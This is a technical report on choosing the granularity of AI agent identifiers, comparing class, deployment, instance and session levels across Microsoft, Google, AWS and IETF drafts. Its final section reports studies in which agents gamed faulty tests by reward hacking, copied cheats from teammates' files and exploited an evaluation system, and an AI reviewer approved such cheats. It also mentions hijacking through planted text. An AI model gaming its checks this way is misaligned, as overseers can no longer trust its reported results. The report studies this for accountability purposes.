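# Choosing the granularity of AI agent identifiers: class, deployment, instance or session

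## What can an identifier for an AI agent point to?

An AI agent is a program that calls a language model repeatedly, letting the model choose which tools or outside services to use, until the task is over. Agents already answer customers, write code and send email. The services they call need a way to tell them apart, which an identifier provides. An identifier is a string that names something, such as a serial number.

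An AI agent is harder to identify than a physical product because software is so easy to copy. A company can write one support agent, install it in two regions, run a hundred copies in each, and have every copy talk to several customers at once. If one of those conversations ends in a refund that nobody approved, "the agent" responsible could mean the program as the company designed it, the installation in one region, a single running copy, or the one conversation. An identifier's granularity is which of these it refers to, and the company has to choose it before something goes wrong.

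Chan, Kolt and colleagues (2024), in *IDs for AI Systems*, argued for fine-grained agent identifiers by comparing them to aircraft tail numbers. A tail number belongs to one particular Boeing 747, and a regulator can use it to look up that aircraft's incidents and repairs. The model name, "Boeing 747", is the right level for a design fault common to all 747s. The record for a tail number can also link to facts about the model, so a fine-grained identifier need not lose the coarser information. The comparison is incomplete because anyone with the right software can copy an agent in mid-conversation, which is impossible with an aircraft in flight. This copying causes much of the difficulty with agent identifiers.

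### The four levels

An agent class is all the copies of an agent that share the same code, instructions and model, wherever they run. A deployment is one installation of a class, run by one operator in one environment under one configuration. An instance is one running copy of the agent's software, such as a process or a container (a sealed package in which a program runs with its own files). A session is a series of interactions with its own context, meaning the text and history the model works from.

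Deciding where one class ends and another begins takes some judgement. Chan and colleagues, who call roughly this level a "system", would change the system's identifier whenever the underlying model changes. They would give a fine-tuned version (one that somebody has trained further on their own data) a new identifier with a link to the original. *AI Identity* (2026), a survey of standards for agents, instead separates the model, the agent as configured with instructions and tools, and the workload, a particular process running on a particular host. Under that scheme, one configured agent may run as thousands of workloads at once.

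Instance and session are the easiest pair to confuse. Two sessions on one instance share a machine and its faults, but they process different text. If a customer pastes in text with hidden instructions that hijack the model, those instructions enter only that session's context and don't affect the other session. However, Chan and colleagues note that two conversations on one graphics processor could interfere with each other through errors or shortcuts in the computation.

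### A support agent in numbers

For example, a retailer might run one class of support agent in two deployments, one in Europe and one in the US, with 100 instances in each. Each instance serves five sessions at once and runs for a day before a new one replaces it. Sessions last ten minutes, and 100 start every minute across the two deployments, day and night.

At any moment, 100 × 10 = 1,000 sessions are open, which matches 200 instances with five sessions each. A day has 1,440 minutes, so the retailer's agent holds 144,000 sessions a day. Real traffic has peaks and real sessions vary in length, but this example assumes a constant rate and session length to keep the arithmetic simple.

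| Level | Existing at any moment | New identifiers per day | Sessions per day under one identifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent class | 1 | none (1 standing) | 144,000 |
| Deployment | 2 | none (2 standing) | 72,000 |
| Instance | 200 | 200 | 720 |
| Session | 1,000 | 144,000 | 1 |

The number of identifiers grows very unevenly from one level to the next. Going from class to deployment doubles it, and going from instance to session multiplies the daily number by 720. Over a year, the retailer would create 73,000 instance identifiers and about 52.6 million session identifiers, but it would still have one class and two deployments.

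### From a name to an access decision

Suppose a customer asks about a parcel, and the agent needs to read the order from the retailer's database. The agent's software presents its identifier, but this alone doesn't prove that the request came from the agent, since any program can send the same string. *Workload Identifier* (Rosomakho and Salowey, 2026), a draft standard at the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF, which writes many of the internet's technical standards), forbids a service from treating an identifier as authenticated when it arrives as plain text in a request.

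The identifier has to arrive inside a credential, a signed certificate or token that ties it to a cryptographic key or otherwise lets its holder prove the identity. *Workload Identity in a Multi System Environment (WIMSE) Architecture* (Salowey, Rosomakho and Tschofenig, 2026) describes a credential made up of a signed document and a private key. The document contains the identifier and the matching public key, and the software shows it to others. The software keeps the private key secret and proves that it holds the key by doing a calculation that nobody could do without it. Simpler tokens have no such key, so a thief who copies one can use it elsewhere. *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026) applies the same reasoning to agents and requires a credential cryptographically tied to the agent's identifier.

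The issuer is the system that assigns identifiers and signs credentials. It works inside a trust domain, which is the set of systems that share one authority for identities and one set of rules. An organisation can have several trust domains. If the retailer had one for Europe and another for the US, each could contain an identifier ending in "support/instance/17". The two identifiers would refer to different copies of the agent, because the full identifier includes the trust domain.

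The order database is the relying party, the service that receives the agent's credential and decides what to do with it. It verifies the signature and checks the identifier in the credential against its access rules. The identity named in such a rule is the principal.

A system need not have equal numbers of identifiers, credentials and principals. In Entra Agent ID, Microsoft's directory service for agent accounts, each agent identity has an identifier but no credentials of its own, and relies on a shared template to obtain tokens for it. Sessions on AgentCore, the agent-hosting service of Amazon Web Services (AWS), have identifiers but are not principals. The log records a session's identifier beside the principal's, but the session's identifier carries no authority. AWS's *Security model and permissions for Runtime Instances* warns that AgentCore checks the format of a session identifier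 but not whether the session belongs to the caller. If one back-end principal calls on behalf of many customers, a customer who supplies someone else's session identifier can get into that person's conversation unless the operator's own software prevents it.

The issuer decides how granular an identifier is. Rosomakho and Salowey allow an identifier to stand for a service, a class, a deployment, a single instance or some other unit that the trust domain defines. Several instances may share one identifier if the operator intends to treat them as the same workload for authentication, authorization and auditing. They also allow the part of the identifier after the domain to be an opaque value that only the issuer understands. A courier firm that received such a string from the retailer could not tell from the string alone whether it named one copy of the agent or a hundred.

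### Where the levels stop nesting

In the simplest case, the levels form a tree in which a class has deployments, a deployment has instances and an instance has sessions. The retailer's agent fits this tree, even with five sessions on one instance, as long as every session ends on the instance where it began. Long sessions can break the tree by ending on a different instance.

A session can run on more than one instance, as in the hosting service for long tasks that Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* describes. An early version kept the session's record, the loop that calls the model and the workspace for running code in one container, so the session was lost when the container failed. Anthropic's engineers then moved the record to a log outside the container, which the loop keeps adding to. If the loop crashes now, a new one takes the session's identifier, fetches the log and resumes from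 the last event, so any instance identifier in the records changes partway through the conversation. The redesign also lets one session use several workspaces, or none, so it is no longer obvious what "the running copy" refers to. The log keeps every event, but the loop selects and rearranges what the model sees. An investigator can therefore use a session identifier to find the whole history, but not to tell exactly which part of it the model saw.

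Session and instance can also coincide. AWS's *Use isolated sessions for agents* describes giving each session its own small virtual machine and destroying the machine when the session stops. Under this arrangement, the retailer's 200 day-long instances would become 144,000 short ones, and the bottom two rows of the table would show the same daily count. The counts would match only while conversations stayed short. By default, the machine shuts down after 15 idle minutes or 8 hours in total, and the customer's next message starts a new machine under the old session identifier, so a customer who comes back after lunch has one session on two instances.

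AWS has since added an option to run several agents in one session. According to InfoQ's *Multi Agent Collaboration Gets Persistent Compute in Bedrock AgentCore* (2026), a session can run for up to fourteen days on a rented server, where specialised agents can work side by side from a shared directory of code, tests and documentation. Those agents may well belong to different classes, so a session identifier alone would not distinguish the agent that wrote the code from the agent that tested it. *Agentic Communication Networks* (2026) describes the general situation, in which several agents may share a device and one agent may use several devices and sessions at once.

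Even an agent's class can change while it is running. *OAuth 2.0 AI Agent Instance Profile* (McGuinness, 2026), an individual proposal to the IETF, lets an agent send single operations to other models without any change to its credentials. If the operator replaces the agent's main model, the agent needs a new signed statement of what it is but keeps its identifier, even though it now belongs to a different class by the definition above. Chan and colleagues would change at least the part of the identifier that names the system.

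### What people mean by "instance"

Most proposals for fine-grained identifiers ask for one per "instance", and they do not agree on what that is.

Chan and colleagues treat an instance as an abstraction that corresponds to "a context window and an (initial) user", roughly a chat session, regardless of the hardware it runs on. An uninterrupted chat is one instance. Regenerating a reply creates a new instance because the two versions of the conversation can now diverge. Copying one user's conversation for a second user also creates a new instance, as does merging two conversations. They tentatively suggest that reloading a saved chat does not create a new instance, because the chat's earlier history still affects how it will behave.

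These rules all exist because Chan and colleagues want the information attached to an identifier to be causally relevant to the interaction somebody is about to have. An earlier malfunction in the same conversation is relevant, but one in a stranger's conversation usually is not, unless both conversations involve something shared, such as a bank account. Their "instance" is what this report calls a session, or something slightly finer. If one in ten of the retailer's sessions included a single regenerated reply, their rule would add at least 14,400 identifiers a day to the 144,000. They concede that a company hosting agents could not catch every case, because when a user pastes an old conversation into a new chat, the host sees only a new chat.

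The IETF's drafts on workloads use "instance" for running software. Salowey and colleagues define a workload instance as one copy of a workload that is running at a given moment. It could be a container or a virtual machine, and it may last a fraction of a second or several years. The definition does not involve users or conversations. Their definition of "workload" has changed. In July 2025 it was a running instance of software, but by their March 2026 draft it was software that may comprise one or more running instances. Kasselman and colleagues treat an agent as a workload and assign it exactly one identifier. That would have meant one identifier per running copy under the older definition, but may mean one for all hundred copies in Europe under the newer one.

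Two other proposals to the IETF differ from both. McGuinness defines an agent instance as "a specific agent session, task execution, or runtime", which covers two of the four levels, plus the task. The identifier must stay the same when keys change or the instance moves to another machine, so it cannot simply be the name of a process. *Workload Authorization Grant* (Carleton, 2026), an exploratory draft, describes platforms that host many agent instances for each customer, one per chat channel, code repository or pipeline. Each instance has its own configuration and may persist for weeks or months, which makes it closer to a small deployment than to a running copy.

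Microsoft's planning guide for agent identities recommends one identity per "logical agent", meaning an agent with a role of its own. An agent that checks shop inventory and an agent that compares products should have separate identities even if they run side by side, but interchangeable copies of either can share one. Microsoft's account of deployment patterns also advises against a separate identity for each replica of the same code, because it adds overhead without benefiting audit or access control. Its best practices for Entra Agent ID say to "Provision a unique identity per agent instance", which is consistent with this advice if "instance" means a logical agent rather than a replica.

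Philosophers have drawn similar distinctions to decide which part of an AI system would be the individual if it had a mind. *Where is the Mind?* (2026) separates the physical instance, which is particular hardware running the model, from the virtual instance, which is the model as it runs on a single conversation regardless of hardware. It also discusses David Chalmers's proposal of a thread, which continues when a conversation passes from one model to another. *How to Count AIs* (2026) considers legal liability, using the example of an agent that starts seventeen instances of itself to work on a computer network. Under the four levels, this can be counted as either one agent or seventeen, since seventeen running copies can belong to one class, but the levels do not decide who should pay for any damage. The paper also discusses what a copy includes. Someone who copies only the model's weights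 (the numbers it learned in training) may go on to build a quite different class of agent, while copying the whole conversation creates a second session with the same past.

If the retailer were told to give every agent instance its own identifier, the number it needed would depend on what "instance" means. It would need one or two on Microsoft's reading, depending on whether it wants to govern Europe and the US separately. It would need 200 a day if an instance is a running copy, and at least 144,000 a day on Chan and colleagues' definition.

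## Which level do current platforms and standards use?

Microsoft, Google and Amazon issue agent identities at roughly the level of the deployment. On any of the three, the retailer would normally have one or two principals for its support agent, whether it ran 200 copies or 2,000. The platforms differ in what they tie an identity to, which matters when an operator redeploys an agent or splits its work among several. The standards are less definite. The IETF's identifier format can name a unit at any level, and its draft guidance for AI agents requires one identifier per agent but doesn't define what counts as one agent.

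### Microsoft: one identity per role

Deploying an agent with Entra Agent ID can create four objects in a company's directory. The developer first creates a blueprint, a template that holds the credentials and policies for all the agents under it. Adding the blueprint to the directory creates a blueprint principal, which obtains tokens and creates agent identities. The agent runs under an agent identity, which has its own permissions. The fourth object is a user account, which an agent needs only for systems that require one, such as an Exchange mailbox or a Teams channel. Each account belongs to exactly one agent identity.

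Every agent identity has a sponsor from creation, somebody in the business who is accountable for it. Microsoft warns developers against registering an agent as an ordinary application because such a registration has no sponsor and no agent-specific log entries, even if it is labelled an "agent identity".

When one of the retailer's copies needs to read an order, the blueprint obtains a token while acting as the agent identity. All hundred European copies can share that identity, so a new copy will have the same one as the copy it replaces.

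The planning guide's default is one identity per logical agent, but an operator should create one blueprint per trust boundary. A trust boundary encloses systems that share a risk, so the operator has to assume that an attacker who gets into one can reach them all. Agents that share a runtime, secrets, a file system and a network are inside the same boundary. Entra does not determine where the boundaries lie, so the operator has to decide. The decision matters because a stolen blueprint credential can affect every agent identity under that blueprint.

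If the retailer's European and US deployments had separate networks and secrets, they would need two blueprints and therefore at least two agent identities. If they shared everything, one blueprint would be enough, and the number of identities would depend on how the retailer wanted to run them. Microsoft gives three reasons to split an identity: investigators need to know which agent acted, the operator wants to create or shut down the agents independently, or the agents have different responsibilities. The two deployments do the same job, but the retailer would still have a reason to use two identities if it wanted to disable the European deployment without affecting the US one.

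Blueprints are templates for making agents, but they do not correspond one-to-one with agent classes. In Microsoft's retail example, the inventory and product-comparison agents share a blueprint with a third agent that checks suppliers' inventory, because one team builds all three and they run in one environment. The three agents do different work and presumably have different instructions, so they belong to three classes. The retailer's support agent, by contrast, is a single class that might need two blueprints.

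Microsoft describes several common arrangements, and in most of them the number of identities follows the number of distinct jobs or owners:

- A singleton is one agent with one task, often built in a low-code tool such as Copilot Studio. It has one blueprint and one identity. The blueprint may seem redundant here, but it gives the agent the same policies, monitoring and log entries as a larger system.
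- The three retail agents follow the one-per-role arrangement, with one blueprint and three identities. Each identity has permissions only for its own resources.
- An orchestrator is an agent that passes tasks to specialised agents, which other teams may run on other platforms. The orchestrator has its own blueprint, and so does each group of specialised agents on the far side of a trust boundary.
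- An audit agent might have one identity per department, and a security agent one per cloud environment. Microsoft expects between tens and low hundreds of identities in this arrangement.
- A digital worker is a fully autonomous agent with a mailbox, file storage and a presence in Teams. Microsoft's example is an AI sales representative that appears in the company address book and has a human manager. It has one blueprint, one identity and one user account.

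The per-department arrangement is closest to a deployment as defined earlier, because the agents may share all their code and differ only in configuration and permissions. The one-per-role arrangement is closer to a class. A digital worker's identity resembles an employee's account and does not depend on which copy of the software is running.

Entra also supports session-level identities. An orchestrator can create a temporary agent identity for one interaction, let it inherit permissions from the blueprint, and delete it when the session ends. An attacker who took over that identity could use it only until the task ended. However, creating the identity takes an unpredictable amount of time. Microsoft separately advises against creating an identity for each meeting, document or other short-lived object at high volume, which it calls impractical in a directory today. The retailer starts 100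 sessions a minute, so it would have to create and delete 100 directory objects a minute. Temporary identities look better suited to occasional sensitive jobs than to ordinary customer conversations.

For everything else, Microsoft recommends that the operator's own software track session identifiers. An agent's memory usually works this way already. All sessions share one data store, and the software filters records by session identifier when it retrieves them. Microsoft argues that separate identities for memory would add complexity "without a security benefit". Its point about complexity is more convincing than its point about security, which seems too strong. The agent identity has access to the whole store, so if the filter had a bug, one customer could see another's history and Entra would record only a permitted read. A store that checked a separate principal for each session could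 refuse that read.

### Google: the identity follows the hosted resource

Google Cloud bases its Agent Identity service on SPIFFE, the Secure Production Identity Framework for Everyone, an open standard for naming software. When an operator deploys an agent, Google creates a hosted resource with its own ID and derives the agent's identifier from it. The identifier begins with the organisation's trust domain, followed by the name of the Google service and the path to the resource. On Google's runtime for agents, the path gives the project, the location and the resource's ID. The retailer's European identifier might end like this:

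`projects/4821/locations/europe-west1/reasoningEngines/support-eu`

A "reasoning engine" is a type of resource that hosts an agent. Google's access rules use the same string, with a different prefix, as the principal, so the operator grants permissions directly to it. The US deployment would be a separate resource with a different identifier, even if it ran the same software.

At deployment, Google also issues a certificate that lasts 24 hours, and renews it automatically without changing the identifier. Access tokens for Google's own services work only together with the certificate, so a thief cannot use a copied token elsewhere.

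Google says that, unlike with its older service accounts, several workloads do not share an agent identity by default. "Workload" here seems to mean a separately deployed agent rather than a running copy, since the identifier's path has no element for a copy. If 100 copies run behind one hosted resource, they will all share an identifier derived from that resource.

In Google's model, when an operator deletes an agent and deploys a replacement, the replacement gets a new resource ID and therefore a new principal, even if it has the same display name, code and configuration. The old permissions don't apply to it, so the operator has to grant them again. The old grants stay in the access rules, without effect, until somebody removes them.

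Suppose the retailer released a new version every week by deleting and recreating both deployments. After a year it would have used 104 principals, 102 of which would no longer be in use. Its logs would show the European agent under 52 different identifiers, and an investigator would need the retailer's release records to connect them.

Updating an agent in place should leave its Google identifier unchanged, even if the code or model is new, because the identifier comes from the resource. Actions under one identifier can therefore come from different versions of an agent, and identical software can run under different identifiers. Chan and colleagues would have the identifier change with the model, which makes it easier to tell which version acted but harder to keep access rules stable.

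### Amazon: many sessions under one workload identity

An operator who deploys an agent on AgentCore's runtime gets a workload identity automatically. AWS's *Understanding workload identities* explains that the response to the deployment request includes the identity's resource name, which the operator can use in access rules. AgentCore's gateway also creates workload identities for agents deployed through it. If an agent runs elsewhere, such as on the company's own servers, the operator creates the identity manually and chooses its name.

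Unlike a workload in the *AI Identity* survey, an AWS workload identity represents an agent, however many processes the agent runs as. The agent uses this identity to get a workload access token, which lets it retrieve credentials for other services. For example, to check a delivery, the support agent could present its token to AgentCore's credential store and get the key for the courier's tracking service. To access AWS's own services, the agent uses a role, a set of permissions that software can take on. The workload identity stays the same whichever method the agent uses.

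AWS describes the workload identity as a stable anchor that persists across deployment environments. On that description, one identity could cover both of the retailer's deployments and would be at the class level. But automatic creation gives each deployed agent its own identity. AWS also suggests manual creation for operators who need several identities for the same agent in different environments. In practice, an AWS workload identity is at the deployment level unless the operator arranges something else.

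Sessions are more prominent on AgentCore than in Microsoft's or Google's identity models, because each one normally has its own virtual machine and an identifier in the log. But the agent does not act under a separate identity in each session. The retailer's sessions would all run under two workload identities, and an access rule for one of them would apply equally to 72,000 sessions a day.

The user's identity can make up for some of this coarseness. When an Entra agent works for a signed-in user, the token names the user as its subject and the agent as the actor. Google Cloud also records both the agent and the user in its logs. If two employees used the same agent at the same moment, the user's identity would distinguish their requests in the logs without a session or instance identifier, but it would not distinguish two sessions that one employee had open. This helps less with customer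 support agents, because they often act on their own authority for people who have no account in the company's directory.

### The IETF leaves the level to the issuer

A company that uses two of these platforms has identities in two formats. The IETF's Workload Identity in Multi System Environments (WIMSE) working group is writing common standards for software that has to work across such systems. In version 03 of the group's identifier draft, dated 6 July 2026, Rosomakho and Salowey let the issuer set the granularity and let instances share an identifier. SPIFFE identifiers like Google's fit this model, with Google as the issuer that chose the level.

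The draft's examples show how much the choice changes what an identifier refers to. One names the role of an application, and another adds a long random instance number to the same path. A third contains a cryptographic hash, a short value computed from the application's code that comes out different if the code changes at all. Adapted to the retailer, the three could look like this:

- `support/eu` for all the European copies
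- `support/eu/instance/17` for one copy
- `support/sha256/c4db…` for every copy of one exact build, wherever it runs

The hash comes closest to identifying an agent class, but it covers only the material that was hashed. If the support agent calls a model that another company hosts, that company can replace the model without changing the hash. The retailer's agent would then belong to a new class but keep its old identifier.

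At every level, the issuer must keep identifiers unique within the trust domain and should not normally give an old one to a different workload. Relying parties must also compare the complete string, so a rule for `support/eu` does not automatically cover `support/eu/instance/17`.

The working group reached this position while changing its definition of a workload. Its charter, shown in the listing *Workload Identity in Multi System Environments (wimse) Internet Drafts*, has the older definition, a single running instance. In March 2026, Salowey, Rosomakho and Tschofenig presented the new terms in *IETF 125 WIMSE Architecture* but left it to the identifier draft to define what an identifier refers to. That draft leaves the decision to the issuer.

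The terms were still unsettled in July 2026. According to the IETF's notes from that month's meeting, one participant said the architecture had become inconsistent with the group's draft on credentials. Salowey agreed, and a chair asked reviewers to read several of the drafts together so that their terms would match.

The format leaves the level open for a good reason. It has to serve both a payment service with interchangeable copies, where one shared identity is convenient, and systems where every copy needs separate treatment. But an operator that adopts the standard still has to choose the granularity itself. Two companies could both comply while one issued two identifiers for its support agent and the other issued 144,000 a day.

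### AIMS and what counts as one agent

The IETF's guidance specific to AI agents does not clearly narrow this down. In this draft, Kasselman and colleagues, who work at companies including AWS, OpenAI and Okta, combine existing identity standards into a model called the Agent Identity Management System (AIMS). The draft requires exactly one identifier per agent, but parts of it imply different answers to what counts as one agent, so the rule doesn't settle how many identifiers the retailer needs. It defines an agent as a workload that calls a language model and tools repeatedly until it reaches a terminating condition. In the support agent, a single conversation, or even one request within it, fits that definition. Read literally, the definition would give the retailer at least 144,000 agents a day.

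The draft's account of credentials suggests the instance instead. An agent often gets its first credential immediately after "deployment or instantiation", and the system that issues credentials has to handle agents that come and go quickly. If each running copy is an agent, the retailer needs 200 identifiers a day. A third reading relies on the WIMSE definition of a workload, which can include several instances. The draft also requires the identifier to stay stable for the lifetime of the workload identity, because access rules and audit records depend on it, and this reading fits that requirement. On this reading, the retailer has one or two agents.

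The third reading fits best with *Assembly Required*, where Lombardo, one of the draft's authors, writes that the identifier names "the agent workload". Agent instances, by contrast, start, multiply and stop, and most run for only seconds or minutes. Writing access rules for an identifier that lasts a few seconds would make little sense. But neither Lombardo's article nor the draft's rule on identifiers states that copies should share an identifier, so a company that gave every copy its own could also claim to comply.

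Carleton's proposal, which adapts AIMS for hosting platforms, defines an agent more specifically, as a hosted workload with its own identifier, context and configuration. Renaming an agent doesn't change its identifier, and the platform never gives that identifier to another agent. The definition is hard to apply to the retailer's hundred European copies, which share a configuration and have no lasting context of their own.

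Carleton also describes a practice coarser than any of these readings, in which all the agents in an installation share one credential. Platforms do not issue a credential for each agent because the person who creates an agent usually has no authority to set up credentials at the services it will use. A service that receives the shared credential cannot tell which agent made a request.

The WIMSE group discussed AIMS twice before adopting it, and the disagreements were mostly about whether an agent is a workload. The IETF's *WIMSE Interim* (2026) records an online meeting in June at which Kasselman argued that agents are software and that the group should treat them as workloads. Justin Richer, one of the chairs, said the difficult part would be identifying the cases where this holds. According to the IETF notes from July, Arndt Schwenkschuster supported the work but asked for crisp definitions.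 Another participant opposed it for conflating definitions, and a third asked the group to separate agents from workloads. Neither set of minutes records anyone asking whether copies of an agent should share an identifier.

At the July meeting, Karthik Rampalli described a related problem, in which orchestrators start other agents and let them act with the orchestrator's credentials. A relying party then sees every request as the orchestrator's, although several agents with different jobs may be involved. This identification is coarser than in the Microsoft arrangement, which gives each specialised agent its own identity. One participant asked how agents could share a credential whose holder must prove possession of a key. The notes don't include an answer, but agents that run inside one process could presumably use the same key without copying it.

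The group has since adopted AIMS. The IETF's record for the draft by Kasselman and colleagues, last updated on 9 September 2026, lists it as replaced by the working-group document draft-ietf-wimse-aims. Adoption gives the group control of the text but does not make the text a standard. The one-identifier rule comes from version 03, the last under the authors' names. The group can still reword the rule or define what counts as one agent.

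Yaron Sheffer, who supported AIMS, pointed out in a June review that the draft explained how agents get credentials but not what happens when an agent retires (quoted on the group's mailing list by Songbo Bu, 2026). Investigators may need to look up a retired agent's identifier long afterwards, so Sheffer asked how long to keep it and in which registry. Carleton notes a similar gap for relying parties. A platform can stop signing credentials for a retired agent, but other services have no signal yet that the identifier is permanently out of use.

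The platforms already give different answers to the question of what ends an identity, and they also differ in where a session appears:

| Platform or standard | Unit identified | What ends the identity | Where sessions appear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft Entra Agent ID | A logical agent, such as a role or a department's agent; copies share it | Deletion of the agent identity; a temporary identity ends with its task | In the operator's own software, outside the directory |
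| Google Cloud Agent Identity | A hosted resource, so usually one deployment | Deletion of the resource, even if an identical agent replaces it | Not in the agent's identifier |
| Amazon Bedrock AgentCore | A deployed agent, or a unit the operator defines manually | AgentCore manages the identities it creates; the end of a session does not affect them | In a session identifier that the log shows beside the principal; each session normally has its own virtual machine |
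| WIMSE identifier, version 03 | Any unit the issuer chooses | The trust domain's policy | In the identifier only if the issuer names sessions |
| AIMS, version 03 | One agent, with no clear rule on copies | The end of the workload identity's lifetime | Depends on whether a session counts as an agent |

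## How well does each level show which copy acted?

Suppose the retailer's payment service logs a refund that nobody approved. The entry contains the time and the identifier that came with the request. Any session open then under that identifier could have made the refund, so an identifier attributes an action better when fewer open sessions share it. A class identifier leaves all 1,000 open sessions as candidates, a deployment identifier leaves 500, an instance identifier 5 and a session identifier 1.

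The instance identifier cuts the candidates from 500 to 5 and requires only 200 identifiers a day. Session identifiers narrow those five to one but require 144,000 a day. That last step matters if the refund resulted from something a customer typed, because the other four sessions on that instance had nothing to do with it.

### What times and logs add

These counts assume that the retailer knows exactly when the refund happened. If it knows only a window of time, every session open during any part of that window is a candidate. When sessions last 10 minutes and *r* start each minute, a window of *W* minutes leaves *r* × (10 + *W*) candidates. Europe starts 50 sessions a minute, so a clock that might be five minutes fast or slow gives a ten-minute window and 50 × 20 = 1,000 candidates.

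| Identifier in the log | Exact time known | Time known to within 5 minutes either way | Only the starting day known |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent class | 1,000 | 2,000 | 144,000 |
| Deployment | 500 | 1,000 | 72,000 |
| Instance | 5 | 10 | 720 |
| Session | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The agent's software usually keeps an application log of what each session did, which can narrow the candidates further. How much the log helps depends on how common the action is. If one session in a hundred makes a refund, there are 720 refunds a day in Europe, or one every two minutes. With accurate clocks, the retailer could usually match the payment service's entry to one session, even though the identifier names only the deployment. With the ten-minute window, there would be about five possible refunds, and the amount or order number would probably identify the right one.

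Reading an order is much more common. If every session reads the order database five times, there are 360,000 reads a day in Europe, or about four a second, so a timestamp accurate to the second still leaves several candidates. The order number would help here too, provided the application log includes the agent's requests as well as the conversation, because a hijacked agent may look up an order that its customer never mentioned.

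A shared gateway can make it hard to match the two logs. Many companies route requests through gateways, proxies or load balancers. Kasselman and colleagues explain that these often end the agent's encrypted connection and open a new one to the service, so the service no longer sees the agent's certificate. If both of the retailer's deployments used one gateway and the payment service logged only the gateway's identity, the retailer would again have 1,000 candidates, plus any other programs behind the gateway. The agent can avoid this by also signing each request, because the signature passes through the gateway with the request.

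The retailer cannot rule out sessions with missing log entries. If 2% of European sessions failed to write a log, 10 of the 500 open sessions would remain candidates whatever the other 490 logs showed. Someone with write access could also alter the log to attribute the refund to a different session. Kasselman and colleagues require audit records to be tamper-evident, meaning that later changes leave a trace, but this can't show that an entry was true when the software wrote it.

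Identifiers are more useful when the evidence is spread across several companies. Chan and colleagues imagine a user whose agent creates sub-agents at several AI providers and has each one make scam phone calls. The telephone company records each sub-agent's identifier with the call, and the identifier links to the agent that created the sub-agent. The police can follow those links back to the original agent and its user. Without identifiers, the police could still ask internet providers to trace network addresses, so Chan and colleagues conservatively count only the time saved as the benefit in this case.

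They also warn against treating an identifier as conclusive evidence. An attacker could change it in transit, forge one in the issuer's name, or attach a genuine identifier to a different agent. Somebody could then be falsely accused and lack the expertise to find the flaw. In the retailer's case, a session identifier reduces 500 candidates to one only if that identifier is genuine. If an attacker copied it from another session, the retailer would identify the wrong copy.

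### Do identical copies need telling apart?

Microsoft says that giving each replica its own agent identity adds overhead "without any audit, access control, or accountability benefit". Chan and colleagues argue that copies of one system can behave differently because of users' instructions, hijacking or malfunction, so services and investigators need to tell them apart.

Microsoft and Chan and colleagues disagree less than they appear to, because Microsoft is discussing an agent's running copies, while Chan and colleagues use "instance" to mean roughly a session. Microsoft also wants the operator's own software to tell sessions apart. They still disagree about whether anything outside that software needs to distinguish the copies.

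Two of the three causes that Chan and colleagues give, users' instructions and hijacking through planted text, normally work through the context, so they affect one session and not the others on the same instance. If that session moved to a new instance after a crash, the planted text would go with it, and instance identifiers would point to two machines, neither of which was at fault. Microsoft is right that separate identities for replicas add little for problems of this kind.

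Malfunctions are different because they can be specific to one instance. Suppose one European copy starts with an out-of-date refund policy and serves 720 sessions, 1% of Europe's daily total, before it is replaced. If the logs record only the deployment, the wrong refunds look like a 1% error rate across Europe. The retailer can trace them all to one copy if the logs record the instance. This is an audit benefit, so Microsoft's "any" is too strong.

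The retailer could get this benefit without a directory identity for each replica by writing the container's name in every log entry. That would work for an honest mistake such as the old policy file, but it might not work if an attacker controlled the container, because the attacker could write another container's name. If all the copies used one credential, the payment service would have no independent record of which copy acted. If each copy had its own key, the payment service could check which key was used.

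Session labels have the same weakness. An outside service can store an unsigned label from the operator's software but can't tell whether it is correct, so the label's value depends on the operator's software and log. An issuer can strengthen the label by signing the session part of an identifier. Kasselman and colleagues forbid giving the language model access to credentials, because planted text could manipulate it into disclosing them. Similarly, the surrounding software should attach the session label, because a hijacked model might supply a different one.

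### How far copies of one model diverge

Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, tested how much an agent's behaviour depends on what it has seen. Reward hacking means getting a passing score by exploiting a flaw in the grading. The 17 preregistered experiments involved 20,111 agents, which this report would call sessions. Each live model session that submitted work counted as one agent, and an agent that worked for several rounds counted once per round.

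Each agent received a programming problem with one faulty test, which no correct solution could pass. Under the instructions, agents could not treat the test's inputs specially and had to stop and explain if they couldn't complete the task. An honest agent could submit correct code and fail the test, or report the fault. A cheating agent wrote code that produced the wrong answer needed to pass. Most experiments used gpt-5.6-luna, an OpenAI model, and only 7% of its agents cheated when working alone.

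Vaid then put agents in teams with a shared file of their teammates' earlier code. Code that passed the tests appeared in the file as "accepted". Among agents that saw an accepted cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. A later experiment used planted cheats to measure their effect directly. Adding one accepted cheat to the file raised the share of gpt-5.6-luna agents that cheated from 44% to 96%. With gpt-4.1 the share went up from 9% to 86%, and with gpt-5.6-terra it went up from 17% to 58%.

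Part of the difference between lone agents and teams came from the instructions. The team instructions contained a sentence explaining that the system accepts code if it passes the visible tests. When lone agents had that sentence and an empty record, 30 of 68 cheated, compared with 4 of 68 team agents that had an empty record but not the sentence. Agents with different instructions belong to different classes under the definition used here, so a class identifier could separate these two groups, but not agents that had the same instructions and had read different files.

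Two of the experiments help show whether the session is the right unit. In one, agents solved two problems in the same conversation, with an empty record for the second. Of those that had seen an accepted cheat on the first problem, 70% cheated on the second, compared with 32% of those whose first record was empty. In the other, a fresh agent took over the second problem with only the first agent's written notes, and the gap shrank to 39% against 32%, so most of the difference depended on staying in the same conversation. If support agents behave similarly, an agent's bad habits will continue when its session moves to a new instance, but mostly won't carry over to a new session on the old instance.

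A session identifier shows which agent cheated, but not where it found the cheat. Vaid also ran 12 networks of 256 agents, in which each agent could see the previous code of six neighbours. On the first problem, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. To trace a cheat through such a network, an investigator would need to know what each session did and what it read, including rejected work. When an AI reviewer checked submissions, it approved only one of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that saw those cheats went on to cheat.

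Google DeepMind observed a similar spread among 100 agents working on 71 open problems. According to the newsletter Import AI (2026), one agent found an exploit in the evaluation system, and the exploit spread through a shared library and later through direct messages. The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway* traces it to an agent called prover-theta, which saved the discovery in its own memory for future runs. This was possible because the agents had separate names. A log that named only the swarm would have contained the invalid proofs without showing which agent found the exploit.

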